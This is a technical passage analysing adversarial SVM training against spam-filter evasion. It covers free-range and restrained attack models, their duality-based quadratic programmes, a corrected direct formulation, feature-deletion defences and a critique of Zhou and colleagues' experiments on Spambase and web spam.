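Each share s_j occurs in only one term of the sum, so the attacker can decide on each feature separately. If w_j(z_j - x_j) is negative, moving toward the target lowers the score, and he uses the full allowance, s_j = a_j. If it is positive, moving toward the target would raise the score, and he leaves the feature alone. The lowest score he can reach is therefore

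f(x) - Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j(x_j - z_j))

Here the attacker needs to know only the sign of each weight, because each feature has its own allowance and using one leaves the others unchanged. An attacker who minimises his total cost would have to rank the features by how much each lowers the score per unit of cost.

Even this is more than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they write that they make no specific assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who knows nothing about the weights can only move every feature toward z, including those where this raises the score. Suppose the target is z = (0.2, 3), a message with little sales talk and many links. The running example's filter, with w = (2, 1) and b = -3, scores it 0.4 and blocks it. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0, an attacker who turns the message x = (3, 2) into z is therefore blocked too. If he knows that links raise the score, he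 reduces only the sales talk and sends (0.2, 2), which scores -0.6 and passes. A defender who plans for the best reply is being cautious, because he assumes this better-informed attacker.

For the free-range attack, the best reply is to move every feature with a positive weight a fraction C_f of the way to its minimum, and every feature with a negative weight the same fraction of the way to its maximum. This moves x in a straight line toward the corner of the feature space with the lowest score. The free-range attack is therefore a restrained attack with that corner as the target, C_δ = 0 and C_ξ = C_f, provided that x lies within the feature ranges. Unlike a target taken from legitimate mail, the corner may be far from any real legitimate message.

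The example message has a score of 5. Let the spammer's target be z = (1, 0.5), which scores -0.5, and let C_ξ be 1. The relative gaps are 2/4 = 0.5 for the vocabulary and 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 for the links. With C_δ = 0.5, he may close 1 - 0.5·0.5 = 75% of the vocabulary gap and 1 - 0.5·0.6 = 70% of the link gap. He therefore lowers the vocabulary by 1.5 and the links by 1.05, and the score falls by 2·1.5 + 1.05 = 4.05 points. For the free-range attack, let the vocabulary range from 0 to 4 and the links from 0 to 3.

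| Attack | Constant | Altered message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | C_δ = 0.9 | (1.9, 1.31) | 2.11 | Blocked |
| Restrained | C_δ = 0.5 | (1.5, 0.95) | 0.95 | Blocked |
| Restrained | C_δ = 0.1 | (1.1, 0.59) | -0.21 | Passes |
| Free-range | C_f = 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | 1.0 | Blocked |
| Free-range | C_f = 0.7 | (0.9, 0.6) | -0.6 | Passes |

The restrained attack leaves a score of 2.9C_δ - 0.5, so it succeeds only if C_δ is below about 0.17. Because the target is barely on the innocuous side, the spammer has to imitate it almost completely. The free-range attack leaves a score of 5 - 8C_f and succeeds once C_f exceeds 0.625. At C_f = 0.7, the message has slightly less sales vocabulary than the average legitimate message, which the restrained model does not allow.

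In this example the two attacks at 0.5 produce nearly the same message, but only because the spammer lowers the score by reducing both features. Suppose the filter has a third feature, the number of words typical of ordinary business mail, with a weight of -1 and a range from 0 to 10. The spam contains none of these words and the target contains one. At C_f = 0.5 the free-range attacker adds five of them, and the score drops from 1.0 to -4. At C_δ = 0.5 the restrained attacker may add only half a word, and the score drops from 0.95 to 0.45.

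### The position of zero

The restrained attacker can add so little because the word was absent to begin with. The relative gap between zero and any other number is 1, the largest possible, however small the absolute gap is. At C_δ = 1 this makes the share a_j zero, so a feature can't move away from zero or to it. When features count words, the spammer can't introduce a word that his message lacks or completely remove one it contains. Yet Zhou and colleagues use adding innocent words as their example to explain what a displacement is.

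In their runs on web spam, they fix C_δ at 1 and vary C_ξ. The features are counts of byte values, scaled so that each instance has length 1. With C_δ at 1, the attacker whom the defender anticipates therefore can't insert any byte value that a page did not already contain, no matter how high C_ξ is.

It also means that a more innocuous target can weaken the attack. With C_δ = 1, C_ξ = 1 and a message containing 3 units of sales vocabulary, the spammer may remove 1 unit if the target has 1, only 0.19 if it has 0.1, and nothing if it has none. It is hard to see why imitating a more innocuous target should leave a spammer less able to tone down his message.

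An advantage of the ratio is that it does not depend on the units of measurement. If the defender counts links per thousand words instead of per hundred, x_j and z_j both grow tenfold and the relative gap stays the same. But adding a constant to a feature, or subtracting one, can change the gap. Suppose the defender centres the features by subtracting their training means, 2 and 1.25. The message (3, 2) becomes (1, 0.75) and the target (1, 0.5) becomes (-1, -0.75). A filter with the same weights and a constant term of 2.25 gives every message the same score as before. But each feature now has opposite signs in the message and the target, so both relative gaps rise to 1 and both shares become 1 - C_δ. At C_δ = 0.5 the attack now leaves a score of 2.25 instead of 0.95. At C_δ = 0.1 it leaves 0.05 instead of -0.21, so the filter blocks a message that would have passed without centring.

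Only the way the defender records the data has changed, not the filter or the spammer. The same thing happens whenever the mean of a feature lies between the message's value and the target's, as it usually does for a feature that separates the two classes. Researchers often work with data in this form. For instance, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests attacks on detectors of malicious network traffic in a standardised feature space. A C_δ that suits raw counts would describe a much weaker attacker in that space.

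Zhou and colleagues noticed part of this, that at C_δ = 1 a feature cannot move if x_j and z_j lie on different sides of the origin, but they present it as an illustration of how the model works rather than as a problem. Their artificial data are scattered around the origin, with values between about -0.4 and 0.4. For the set in which the classes nearly touch, they fix C_δ at 1, so any feature in which a malicious instance and the centroid have opposite signs cannot move, whatever the value of C_ξ.

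The formula is also undefined when a word is absent from both the message and the target, as most words are in text data, because the ratio is then 0/0. The gap is zero, so the attacker has nowhere to move, but a program that computes the formula literally will run into an error. Setting the ratio to 0 in this case avoids the error. The scientific software library SciPy does the same when it computes the Canberra distance, in which this ratio is one term.

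### Limits instead of prices

Both models set hard limits on the attacker's changes and put no penalty on changes within them. The attacker therefore uses his full allowance wherever it lowers the score, even after the message has crossed the boundary. At C_f = 1, the best reply to the example filter is an empty message with a score of -3, although a real spammer would stop much earlier. Elsewhere in their survey, Kantarcioglu and Xi give the attacker a profit that falls steadily with the size of the change, but they leave this out of the SVM model.

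The limits also apply to each feature individually, with no separate limit on the total change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, make this objection to similar limits in work on decision trees. They argue that a fraudster cares about the combined cost of all the changes he has to make, which limits on single features cannot express.

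The running example supports them. Suppose every unit of change to any feature costs the spammer 1. The restrained attack at C_δ = 0.5 costs him 1.5 + 1.05 = 2.55, and the filter still blocks the message. If he spends the same amount on the vocabulary alone, he can reduce it to 0.45, and the message passes with a score of -0.1. The restrained model rules this out because the vocabulary would fall below the target's value of 1. A defender who set C_δ to 0.5 because he expected the spammer to spend about 2.55 would therefore overlook the attack that works.

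With many features, the limits can instead overestimate the attacker. If a filter uses thousands of words and the attacker may move the value of each one halfway to the target, the limits together allow him to rewrite the whole message. The defender would then be preparing for an attack that few spammers would attempt.

Separate limits make the mathematics much easier, as Kireev and colleagues acknowledge. They split a problem in many dimensions into many one-dimensional problems, which is why the best reply has a simple formula.

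The limits also keep each feature within reasonable bounds. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack designed for images put values as high as 247,739 into a categorical feature when run without limits. With constraints added, the same attack produced valid data. A restrained attack can't produce such out-of-range values, because every altered value lies between two values that have actually occurred or between an actual value and an average.

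A message can be impossible even when each of its feature values is possible. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the literature, lists dependencies between features among the constraints on an attack, and adds that changes which violate them are often easy to detect. In the web spam data, for example, every page has a feature vector of length 1, so raising one value lowers others. Moving each feature separately toward the centroid will generally produce a vector of some other length, which no page could have. The defender is then guarding against instances he will never see, which does not weaken his security but may make the filter stricter than it needs to be.

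### Evasion or poisoning

These models describe evasion attacks, though some later papers discuss them as poisoning attacks. Astorino and colleagues, for example, mention the distinction between free-range and restrained attacks in their summary of work on poisoning. The confusion is understandable because the displacements appear inside the defender's training problem, but the defender puts them there as a forecast of what attackers will do later. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the training data are clean and the simulated attacker changes only test instances.

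Weerasinghe and colleagues turned the restrained attack into real poisoning. Their attacker alters part of the training data so that the classifier will later accept malicious instances as innocuous. He moves each feature of an altered instance a fraction 1 - s of the way to the centroid, where s measures the attack's severity. A severe attack therefore moves the data very little. In evasion the relationship is reversed, and a message has a better chance the closer it comes to the target. In their example with handwritten digits, 9 is the normal class and 7 is the anomaly. A 7 distorted to look like a 9 does little damage when slipped in among the 9s, but an undistorted 7 does much more because the classifier learns to accept 7s.

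## Putting the anticipated attack into the training problem

The adversarial SVM (AD-SVM) of Zhou and colleagues gives each malicious instance x the largest hinge loss that an attacker could cause by altering it:

max over permitted δ of max(0, 1 - f(x) - w·δ)

The free-range or restrained model determines which displacements the attacker can make. Innocuous instances keep their ordinary loss, and ½‖w‖² and C work as before. The new problem is awkward to solve because it contains a second optimisation problem for every malicious instance.

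### From the worst loss to a quadratic programme

The hinge loss never rises when the score rises, so the worst displacement is the one that lowers the score most. If t is the largest drop the attacker can achieve, the worst loss is max(0, 1 - f(x) + t), and his problem becomes

t = max over permitted δ of -w·δ

For a fixed w, this is a linear programme, since -w·δ is linear in δ and both attack models limit δ with linear inequalities. But during training w is also unknown, so w·δ is a product of two unknowns. The defender also can't just add δ as an extra variable, because a solver that minimises the loss would choose the displacement that is best for the defender.

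Linear programming duality removes this difficulty. Every linear programme that maximises has a dual, a second linear programme that minimises over different variables and has the same optimal value. Any permitted values of the dual variables give an upper bound on t, and the best ones give t itself. Since training is also a minimisation, the defender can minimise over w and the dual variables together.

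For the free-range attack, the dual has two non-negative variables per feature, u_j for the lower limit on δ_j and v_j for the upper limit, with u_j - v_j = w_j. The drop from feature j is then -w_jδ_j = u_j(-δ_j) + v_jδ_j. Since -δ_j is at most C_f(x_j - min_j) and δ_j is at most C_f(max_j - x_j), the total drop is at most

C_f Σ_j [u_j(x_j - min_j) + v_j(max_j - x_j)]

In the running example, w = (2, 1), x = (3, 2), the first feature ranges from 0 to 4 and the second from 0 to 3, and C_f = 0.5. Both weights are positive, so the best choice is u = (2, 1) and v = (0, 0). The bound is 0.5(2·3 + 1·2) = 4, which is how much the free-range attacker lowered the score, from 5 to 1.

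The last step replaces each hinge loss with a slack variable ξ_i, as in the ordinary SVM. The full programme against the free-range attack is

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i over w, b, ξ, t, u and v

subject to, for every training instance i and feature j,

ξ_i ≥ 0 and ξ_i ≥ 1 - y_i(w·x_i + b) + t_i

t_i ≥ C_f Σ_j [u_ij(x_ij - min_j) + v_ij(max_j - x_ij)]

u_ij - v_ij = w_j if i is malicious, and 0 if i is innocuous

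u_ij ≥ 0 and v_ij ≥ 0

For the restrained attack, u_ij belongs to the upper limit on movement toward the target and v_ij to the lower limit. The second and third lines of constraints become

t_i ≥ Σ_j a_ij(z_ij - x_ij)² u_ij

(v_ij - u_ij)(z_ij - x_ij) = w_j if i is malicious, and 0 if i is innocuous

The ranges, the targets and the shares a_ij are all numbers that the defender computes before training. Every constraint is therefore linear, the objective is convex, and a standard solver will find the global optimum. Zhou and colleagues used CVX, a MATLAB package for convex problems.

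Modelling the attack makes the training problem much larger. With n training instances and d features, an ordinary SVM has n + d + 1 variables, and the new programme adds n(2d + 1). The email spam test, with about 230 training messages and 57 features, needed 26,738 variables instead of 288. The web spam test, with 3,500 pages and 254 features, needed almost 1.8 million instead of 3,755. This may be why only 10% of the available training messages and 2% of the pages were used for training.

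### When a feature already equals its target

The programme for the restrained attack, as printed, has a flaw. If x_ij = z_ij for some malicious instance i, the last constraint becomes 0 = w_j. All instances share the same w, so a single match makes the filter ignore feature j in all mail.

The duality step is correct, but the attacker's problem to which it is applied leaves out a constraint. When x_j and z_j are equal, only the separate condition |δ_j| ≤ |z_j - x_j| keeps the feature fixed, and the optimisation problem does not include that condition. The attacker in the programme can therefore change the feature without limit, and the classifier can defend against this only by giving the feature a weight of zero.

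Such coincidences are common in text. If a word occurs in much of the spam but in none of the legitimate training mail, the centroid of the legitimate mail has the value 0 for it. If even one spam message lacks the word, x_ij and z_ij are both 0, and the programme discards the word, although it is strong evidence of spam. If the target is a single legitimate message, the programme discards every word that both the target and a spam message lack, which is most of the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues report good accuracy on email spam, so their code presumably handles this case differently from the printed programme.

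Near-coincidences are harmless in theory but can cause numerical problems in a solver. If the gap is 0.001, u_ij may have to be a thousand times as large as w_j, while the coefficient of u_ij in the bound on t_i is below one millionth.

A more direct derivation avoids both problems. The largest drop from a restrained attack is Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j(x_j - z_j)), as the attacker's best reply showed, and the defender can put this formula straight into the training problem:

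minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ_innocuous max(0, 1 + f(x_i)) + C Σ_malicious max(0, 1 - f(x_i) + Σ_j a_ij max(0, w_j(x_ij - z_ij)))

If x_ij = z_ij, the term for that feature is zero whatever the weight, so the filter can still use the feature. The problem is still convex. Each inner term is convex because it is the larger of zero and a linear function of w, and adding such terms or taking the larger of zero and their sum preserves convexity.

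The formula also makes nearly all the extra variables unnecessary. The attacker's best reply depends only on the signs of the weights, so the defender can compute each feature's altered value before training, low_ij for a positive weight and high_ij for a negative one:

low_ij = x_ij - a_ij max(0, x_ij - z_ij)

high_ij = x_ij + a_ij max(0, z_ij - x_ij)

He then writes each weight as w_j = p_j - q_j, with p_j and q_j both non-negative, and requires for every malicious instance that

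Σ_j (p_j low_ij - q_j high_ij) + b ≥ 1 - ξ_i

Because low_ij is never above high_ij, making p_j and q_j both larger than necessary could only lower the left-hand side, so it never improves the solution. This version has 2d + n + 1 variables, 345 for the email data and 4,009 for the web pages, so an AD-SVM is hardly larger than an ordinary SVM. The same method works for the free-range attack, with the minimum and maximum of the feature in place of the target.

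### What the anticipated attack does to the weights

Suppose the spammer can tone down his sales vocabulary but cannot remove links, perhaps because he is paid to include them. The defender sets C_ξ to 0 for the links and to 1 for the vocabulary, with C_δ = 0.5. With the target z = (1, 0.5), the spammer can lower the vocabulary of his message (3, 2) from 3 to 1.5. Under the weights (2, 1) and the constant -3, the score falls from 5 to 2. Under the weights (1, 2), which have the same length, and the same constant, it falls from 4 to 2.5. The second filter classifies the original message as spam by a smaller margin than the first, but the altered message by a larger one, because it gives more weight to the links, which the spammer cannot change.

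Those two filters were not trained, and both would have zero loss on the message. To see what training does, suppose the message (3, 2) is the only malicious instance and the target (1, 0.5) is the only innocuous one, with C = 1.

| | Ordinary SVM | AD-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.64, 0.48) | (0.4, 1.2) |
| Constant | -1.88 | -2 |
| Score of the spam message | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Score after the attack | 0.04 | 1.00 |
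| Score of the legitimate message | -1.00 | -1.00 |
| Distance from the boundary to the legitimate message | 1.25 | 0.79 |

The ordinary SVM puts the boundary halfway between the two messages. The attack moves the spam so close to this boundary that the slightest further change would get it through. The AD-SVM puts the boundary halfway between the legitimate message and the altered spam message, (1.5, 2). The weight on links becomes three times the weight on vocabulary, up from three quarters of it. The weight vector is 0.8 times the difference between the altered message and the legitimate one.

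The last row shows that the boundary has moved closer to the legitimate message, so a slightly unusual legitimate message is more likely to fall on the wrong side. The defender accepts this higher risk of false alarms, even when there is no attack, in exchange for better protection against one.

The shift in the weights depends on the attack model's assumptions, some of which are questionable. Suppose a spam message uses one word 3 times and a legitimate message uses it once, while a second word occurs twice in the spam and never in the legitimate message. The absolute gap is 2 for both words, so an ordinary SVM trained on these two messages gives them the same weight. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, the restrained attacker may close 75% of the first gap but only 50% of the second, because the relative gap is larger when one value is zero. After the attack, the gaps are 0.5 and 1, so the AD-SVM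 gives the second word twice the weight of the first. This weighting assumes the spammer cannot remove the second word completely, but a spammer can do so by misspelling it, for example by writing "che4p" instead of "cheap".

If the anticipated attack is strong enough, training produces no usable filter. Suppose the attacker can move every malicious instance all the way to the centroid of the innocuous data (C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0). Each malicious instance can then score no more than the centroid, whose score is the average score of the innocuous instances. Avoiding loss on the malicious class requires this average to be at least 1, while avoiding loss on the innocuous class requires it to be at most -1. If the classes are equal in size, the total loss is therefore at least 2 for every pair of one malicious and one innocuous instance, whatever the weights. A filter with w = 0 achieves this minimum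 and has zero norm, so training returns it. This filter gives every message the same score and therefore blocks either everything or nothing. If the classes differ in size, it assigns every message to the larger one. The free-range attack at C_f = 1 leads to the same result if the feature ranges cover the innocuous data, and some of the most pessimistic filters in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues appear to have ended up this way.

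### Robustness as a penalty on the weights

The largest drop in score also gives the worst loss under other limits on the attacker. If the attacker can move each malicious instance by a straight-line distance of up to r, the largest drop is r‖w‖, as it was for the smallest successful attack on a fixed filter. The worst loss is then max(0, 1 - f(x) + r‖w‖), so anticipating the attack amounts to penalizing the length of w.

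An ordinary SVM already penalises the length of w, which suggests that it may already be robust to some attack. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, identified the attack. Their attacker has one budget c for the whole training set, and the lengths of all his displacements together may not exceed it. If no hyperplane separates the training data, the worst total hinge loss he can cause is exactly

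c‖w‖ + Σ_i max(0, 1 - y_i f(x_i))

The proof starts from the fact that moving an instance by a distance s can raise its hinge loss by at most s‖w‖, so the whole budget c can add at most c‖w‖. The attacker achieves this maximum by using the whole budget on an instance that the classifier already gets wrong. Such an instance always exists because the data are not separable. In the example filter, with ‖w‖ = 2.24, a spam message at (1, 0.5) has a score of -0.5 and a loss of 1.5. A budget of 1 raises this loss to 3.74. Using the same budget on the message at (3, 2) would lower its score from 5 to 2.76 but leave its loss at zero. If the data are separable, the attacker may have to waste part of his budget in this way, so the formula gives only an upper bound.

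The result uses ‖w‖ where the usual SVM has ½‖w‖², but the two penalties yield the same classifiers for suitable constants, so every ordinary SVM trained on non-separable data is also a robust one. This robustness offers little protection against spammers, though, because it assumes an attacker who must divide a fixed budget among all the messages. Xu and colleagues call separate limits for each instance overly conservative, since m instances with a budget of c each allow a total displacement of mc. Their argument is a good one for measurement noise, which rarely pushes every instance in the worst direction at once, and they cite experiments in which ordinary SVMs often did better on neutral noise than SVMs built for separate worst cases. But separate limits are more realistic for evasion, because a spammer does push all his messages in the worst direction, and rewriting one does not make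 it harder to rewrite the next.

A second reason their theorem doesn't cover the restrained attack is that it requires a symmetric set of displacements, where an instance can move as far in one direction as in the opposite one. A restrained attacker can only move an instance toward the target.

The choice of limits also determines what kind of weights the defender ends up with:

| What the attacker may do to each malicious instance | Largest drop in the score | Effect on the weights |
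|---|---|---|
| Move it a straight-line distance of up to r | r times the length of w | Shrinks w as a whole |
| Change every feature by up to r | r times the sum of the absolute weights | Sets many weights to zero |
| Close a share a_j of each gap to the target | Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j(x_j - z_j)) | Favours features with a wide gap left after the attack |
| Delete up to K features | Sum of the K largest products w_j x_j | Spreads weight over many features |

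The second and fourth rows lead to opposite defences. An attacker who can change every feature a little benefits from each non-zero weight, so the defender drops features whose values differ too little between the classes. If the attacker can instead delete a few features, he benefits from large weights, and the defender spreads the weights out. Preparing for the wrong one of these attacks may leave the defender more exposed than doing nothing.

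Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, model the attack by how much it changes the classifier's score, not by how far it moves the instance. They train with the loss max(0, 2 - y·f(x)/ζ), where ζ is the most an attacker can change any score. The loss is zero only when the score is on the correct side by at least 2ζ. Any instance that the attacker could push across the boundary has a loss of at least 1, so the average training loss is never below the share of such instances. They prove that, with high probability, the error rate on future attacked data exceeds this average by no more than an amount that shrinks as the training set grows. For a linear classifier, training is a linear programme. But ζ is the same for every instance, so the method cannot account for a spam message close to its target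 having less room to move than one far away.

### Deleting up to K features

Globerson and Roweis followed the same steps six years before the AD-SVM. They formulated the worst case for each instance, took its dual, and obtained a single quadratic programme. In their model, deleting a feature sets it to zero, which removes y·w_j x_j from the instance's margin. The attacker deletes the K features for which this product is largest.

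In the example, the filter with weights (2, 1) gives the message 6 points for its vocabulary and 2 for its links. If K = 1, the attacker deletes the vocabulary, and the score falls from 5 to -1. With weights (1, 2), the vocabulary contributes 3 points and the links 4, so the attacker deletes the links and the score falls from 4 to 0. The best filter of the same length and with the same constant has weights (1.24, 1.86), so each feature contributes 3.72 points. It scores the message 4.44 before the attack and 0.72 after it.

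Choosing K features out of d looks like a combinatorial problem, but the attacker could be allowed to delete fractions of features without gaining anything by it. This relaxed problem is a linear programme, and its dual gives the total of the K largest contributions as

min over θ of Kθ + Σ_j max(0, y·w_j x_j - θ)

At the optimum, θ is the Kth largest contribution, and the sum is the total amount by which the larger contributions exceed it. The limit K applies to all the features together, so the attacker's decision about one feature depends on the others. The split into p_j and q_j that makes the AD-SVM problem smaller is therefore not enough here. The programme has on the order of nd variables, and Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand instances with a thousand features.

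Unlike the AD-SVM, their classifier is trained against an attacker who can alter instances of both classes. This assumption fits one of their examples, a camera with failing pixels, better than it fits spam.

They tested the classifier on pairs of handwritten digits, with only 50 training images per digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels of each test image at random. Its error rate rose more slowly than that of an ordinary linear SVM. The best K was well below the number of deleted pixels (25 for telling fours from sevens with 50 pixels missing), which makes sense because random deletion does less damage than the worst case. On a set of 4,601 emails, with 50 used for training, the classifier beat the SVM even when nothing was deleted. The authors suggest that the spam was already changing or that the SVM had overfitted such a small sample. On one author's mail, the classifier did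 better than the SVM with up to 20 deleted words. Beyond that, neither beat always predicting the more common class.

These results show robustness to missing data more than to an attacker, since the deletions were random. In the digit tests, and apparently in the spam tests too, K was also tuned on held-out data with the same number of deletions as the test data, and a defender would not know that number in advance.

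In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir later replaced the quadratic programme with an approximation that linear programming can solve. They also developed an online version, which updates the classifier as each new instance arrives.

### Training without a general-purpose solver

The direct form of the AD-SVM does not need a quadratic programming solver. Its objective has kinks, at which the gradient is undefined, but a subgradient, the slope of any line or plane that touches the function from below, can take the gradient's place. For the AD-SVM, a subgradient is easy to find:

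1. Compute the attacker's best reply to the current weights for every malicious instance.
2. Take one small step of ordinary SVM training, with the altered instances in place of the originals.
3. Go back to the original instances and repeat, with a slightly smaller step.

This resembles the contest that Dalvi and colleagues ran between a spammer and a filter, in which each side responded fully to the other's last move. That contest never settled because the same words went in and out of use. Here, the filter changes only slightly before the attacker responds again. Because the whole problem is convex, the steps converge to the optimum if they shrink at a suitable rate.

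Shrinking the steps matters, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study training with steps of constant size. Their classifier is linear but uses the logistic loss, which is similar to the hinge loss but smooth, and their attacker may change every feature of every instance by up to a fixed amount. They assume that a hyperplane can still separate the classes after any such attack. The weights then always approach the direction with the widest margin against the attack, but very slowly. For any attack strength and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed positive level after that many steps, and the loss can rise again infinitely often. Without an attack, large steps also make the loss fluctuate at first, but after some point it only falls.

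One of their examples also shows how far an anticipated attack can shift the weights. It has two instances of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a boundary that passes through the origin. Ordinary training approaches weights in the ratio 2 to 1. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 can reduce the second feature of the first instance to zero, and the best defence then gives that feature no weight.

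The AD-SVM has a different loss and an additional term, ½‖w‖², so these theorems don't apply to it directly. They still suggest that a defender should not copy the step sizes that work for an ordinary classifier and stop training when the loss looks flat.

In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) remove the kinks that the attack introduces into the training objective. When the attacker can move every instance by the same distance, the same penalty on the weights appears in every instance's loss. They replace this penalty with one additional variable, which must be at least as large as the penalty. This leaves a smooth function to minimize under a simple constraint. If a gradient step violates the constraint, the algorithm moves to the nearest point that satisfies it.

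Their method has a much faster guaranteed rate than plain subgradient steps. Reducing the remaining error a hundredfold can take 10,000 times as many steps with plain subgradient steps, but 100 times as many with their method, and only 10 times as many when it uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. The term ½‖w‖² in the AD-SVM should narrow this difference somewhat. For large training sets, they recommend a variant called SAGA, which looks at one instance per step and reuses stored gradients for the others.

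Their most striking timing is for a regression on the genomes of 504 lines of wheat. A solver built for the purpose finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a general convex optimisation package, had not finished after a day. This is only weak evidence of how fast SVM training would be, because the regression algorithm is a different one. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the regression solver as a component of a larger method.

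The classification method needs a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss or the squared hinge loss, so the ordinary hinge loss is unsuitable because it has a kink at 1. The method also requires the penalty to be the same for every instance, but the penalty varies under the restrained attack. The split into p_j and q_j solves this second problem because it makes the worst score linear in the variables and leaves only the constraint that they cannot be negative. A defender who squares the hinge loss could therefore train an AD-SVM with the faster algorithm and would only have to set any negative p_j or q_j to zero after each step.

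All this depends on the score being linear in the features. If it is not, the attacker's problem may have many local optima. Programmers of neural networks approximate the worst case by taking several gradient steps for each training example, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a single step is exact for a linear model. Kernel SVMs, which draw curved boundaries, have the same difficulty as neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) derives a convex approximation for two classes, but its approximation for more than two classes is not convex. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) also extends results on linear models to more flexible ones.

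### Separate attacks and fixed legitimate mail

The AD-SVM assumes that the attacker chooses the best change for each malicious instance separately. A real spammer may use a program that makes the same change to every message. If only the straight-line distance counts, the assumption makes no difference, because the best displacement is the same for every message. In the restrained model, the best displacement depends on where each message lies relative to the target, so a defender who plans for separate attacks prepares for more than such a spammer can do.

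Globerson and Roweis considered an attacker who has to delete the same features from every instance. Planning for this attacker is less pessimistic than planning for a separate attack on each instance, but much harder. The defender's problem is still convex, but finding the worst deletion may require trying every set of K features, and for 57 features and K = 10 there are about 43 billion sets. Modelling separate attacks is therefore partly a computational convenience.

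The programme also fixes the target z, so the attacker responds to the weights but never switches targets. The defender can relax this assumption without losing convexity by listing several plausible targets, such as the centroid, a typical newsletter and a typical personal note, and applying the constraint on a malicious instance once for each. Training then accounts for whichever target would help the spammer most.

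Finally, the attacker is assumed to leave innocuous instances unchanged. Zhou and colleagues mention that a defender could drop this assumption too, by giving innocuous instances a worst-case loss. This would make sense if an attacker might tamper with a competitor's newsletters to get them blocked. Against ordinary spammers, it would only leave less room between the two classes.

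## What the experiments show, and how to test a defended classifier

Zhou and colleagues tested the AD-SVM on two artificial datasets and two real ones. The artificial sets have two features each, and the classes are well separated in one set and nearly touch in the other. The real sets are Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, and a collection of 350,000 web pages with 254 features, many of them spam pages. The researchers used half of each real set for testing and trained the filters on a small sample of the other half. The published accuracies are averages over 100 runs for the artificial data and 10 for the real data.

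The experiments compared the AD-SVM with an ordinary SVM and a one-class SVM, which learns the region one class occupies and assigns everything outside it to the other class. On the real data, the one-class SVM's accuracy was below 0.7 even without an attack, so the ordinary SVM is the more useful comparison.

### The simulated attack

For each malicious test item, the simulated attacker picks a random innocuous test item and moves every feature the same fraction of the way toward it. This fraction is the strength of the attack. At strength 0 nothing changes, and at strength 1 the malicious item becomes a copy of the innocuous one. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose an attack that matches neither the free-range nor the restrained model. This makes their test fairer than the one by Dalvi and colleagues, where the filter was tested against exactly the attack it was built for.

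Since the score is linear, an altered item's score is a weighted average of its original score and the score of the item it imitates. If a spam message scores 5 and the legitimate message it imitates scores -3, an attack of strength 0.5 lowers the spam score to 1, and the filter still blocks the message. At strength 0.7 the score is 0.3·5 - 0.7·3 = -0.6, and the message passes.

The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary SVM and of some AD-SVMs trained against the restrained attack, with the other constant fixed at 1 in each case.

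| Data | Classifier | No attack | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.7 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, well apart | SVM | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| | AD-SVM, C_δ = 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.954 | 0.500 |
| Artificial, nearly touching | SVM | 0.930 | 0.714 | 0.574 | 0.500 |
| | AD-SVM, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.578 | 0.500 |
| Spambase | SVM | 0.884 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.591 |
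| | AD-SVM, C_δ = 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.586 |
| | AD-SVM, C_δ = 0.1 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.597 |
| Web pages | SVM | 0.871 | 0.659 | 0.512 | 0.428 |
| | AD-SVM, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.772 | 0.641 | 0.454 |
| | AD-SVM, C_ξ = 0.9 | 0.822 | 0.749 | 0.671 | 0.478 |

The AD-SVM clearly does better under attack on three of the four datasets. On Spambase at attack strength 0.5, the AD-SVM with C_δ = 0.5 is 8.8 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary SVM, and it loses only one point when there is no attack. On the web pages, it gains 11.3 points under attack and loses 1.6 without one.

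The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs, but it tests the ordinary SVM on Spambase in two separate comparisons, one for each attack model. At attack strength 0.5, the SVM's accuracy is 0.761 in one and 0.742 in the other, although the method and the data are the same. Differences of one or two percentage points on Spambase therefore mean little, including the apparent slight advantage of the AD-SVM with C_δ = 0.7 over the ordinary SVM when there is no attack (0.888 against 0.884).

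On the artificial data whose classes nearly touch, the AD-SVM's advantage never reaches one percentage point, and the value of C_ξ makes almost no difference. At attack strength 0.5, the accuracy is 0.718 for C_ξ = 0.1 and 0.719 for C_ξ = 0.9. This is to be expected, because Zhou and colleagues fixed C_δ at 1 here, and the restrained attack can then hardly move data scattered around zero.

When there is no attack, the restrained AD-SVM loses no accuracy on the web pages at C_ξ = 0.1 and almost none at 0.3, but at C_ξ = 0.9 its accuracy is 0.822 instead of 0.871. The paper's claim that it loses nothing without an attack is therefore wrong for C_ξ = 0.9.

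AD-SVMs trained against the free-range attack did about as well on Spambase as those trained against the restrained one. For example, C_f = 0.5 gave an accuracy of 0.870 without an attack and 0.836 at strength 0.5. On the web pages they did much worse. C_f = 0.3 reduced the accuracy without an attack from 0.874 to 0.760, and the gain at strength 0.5 was smaller than the restrained model's. So the evidence that the restrained model is better to train against comes mainly from the web pages and the artificial data.

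### Filters that give one answer to everything

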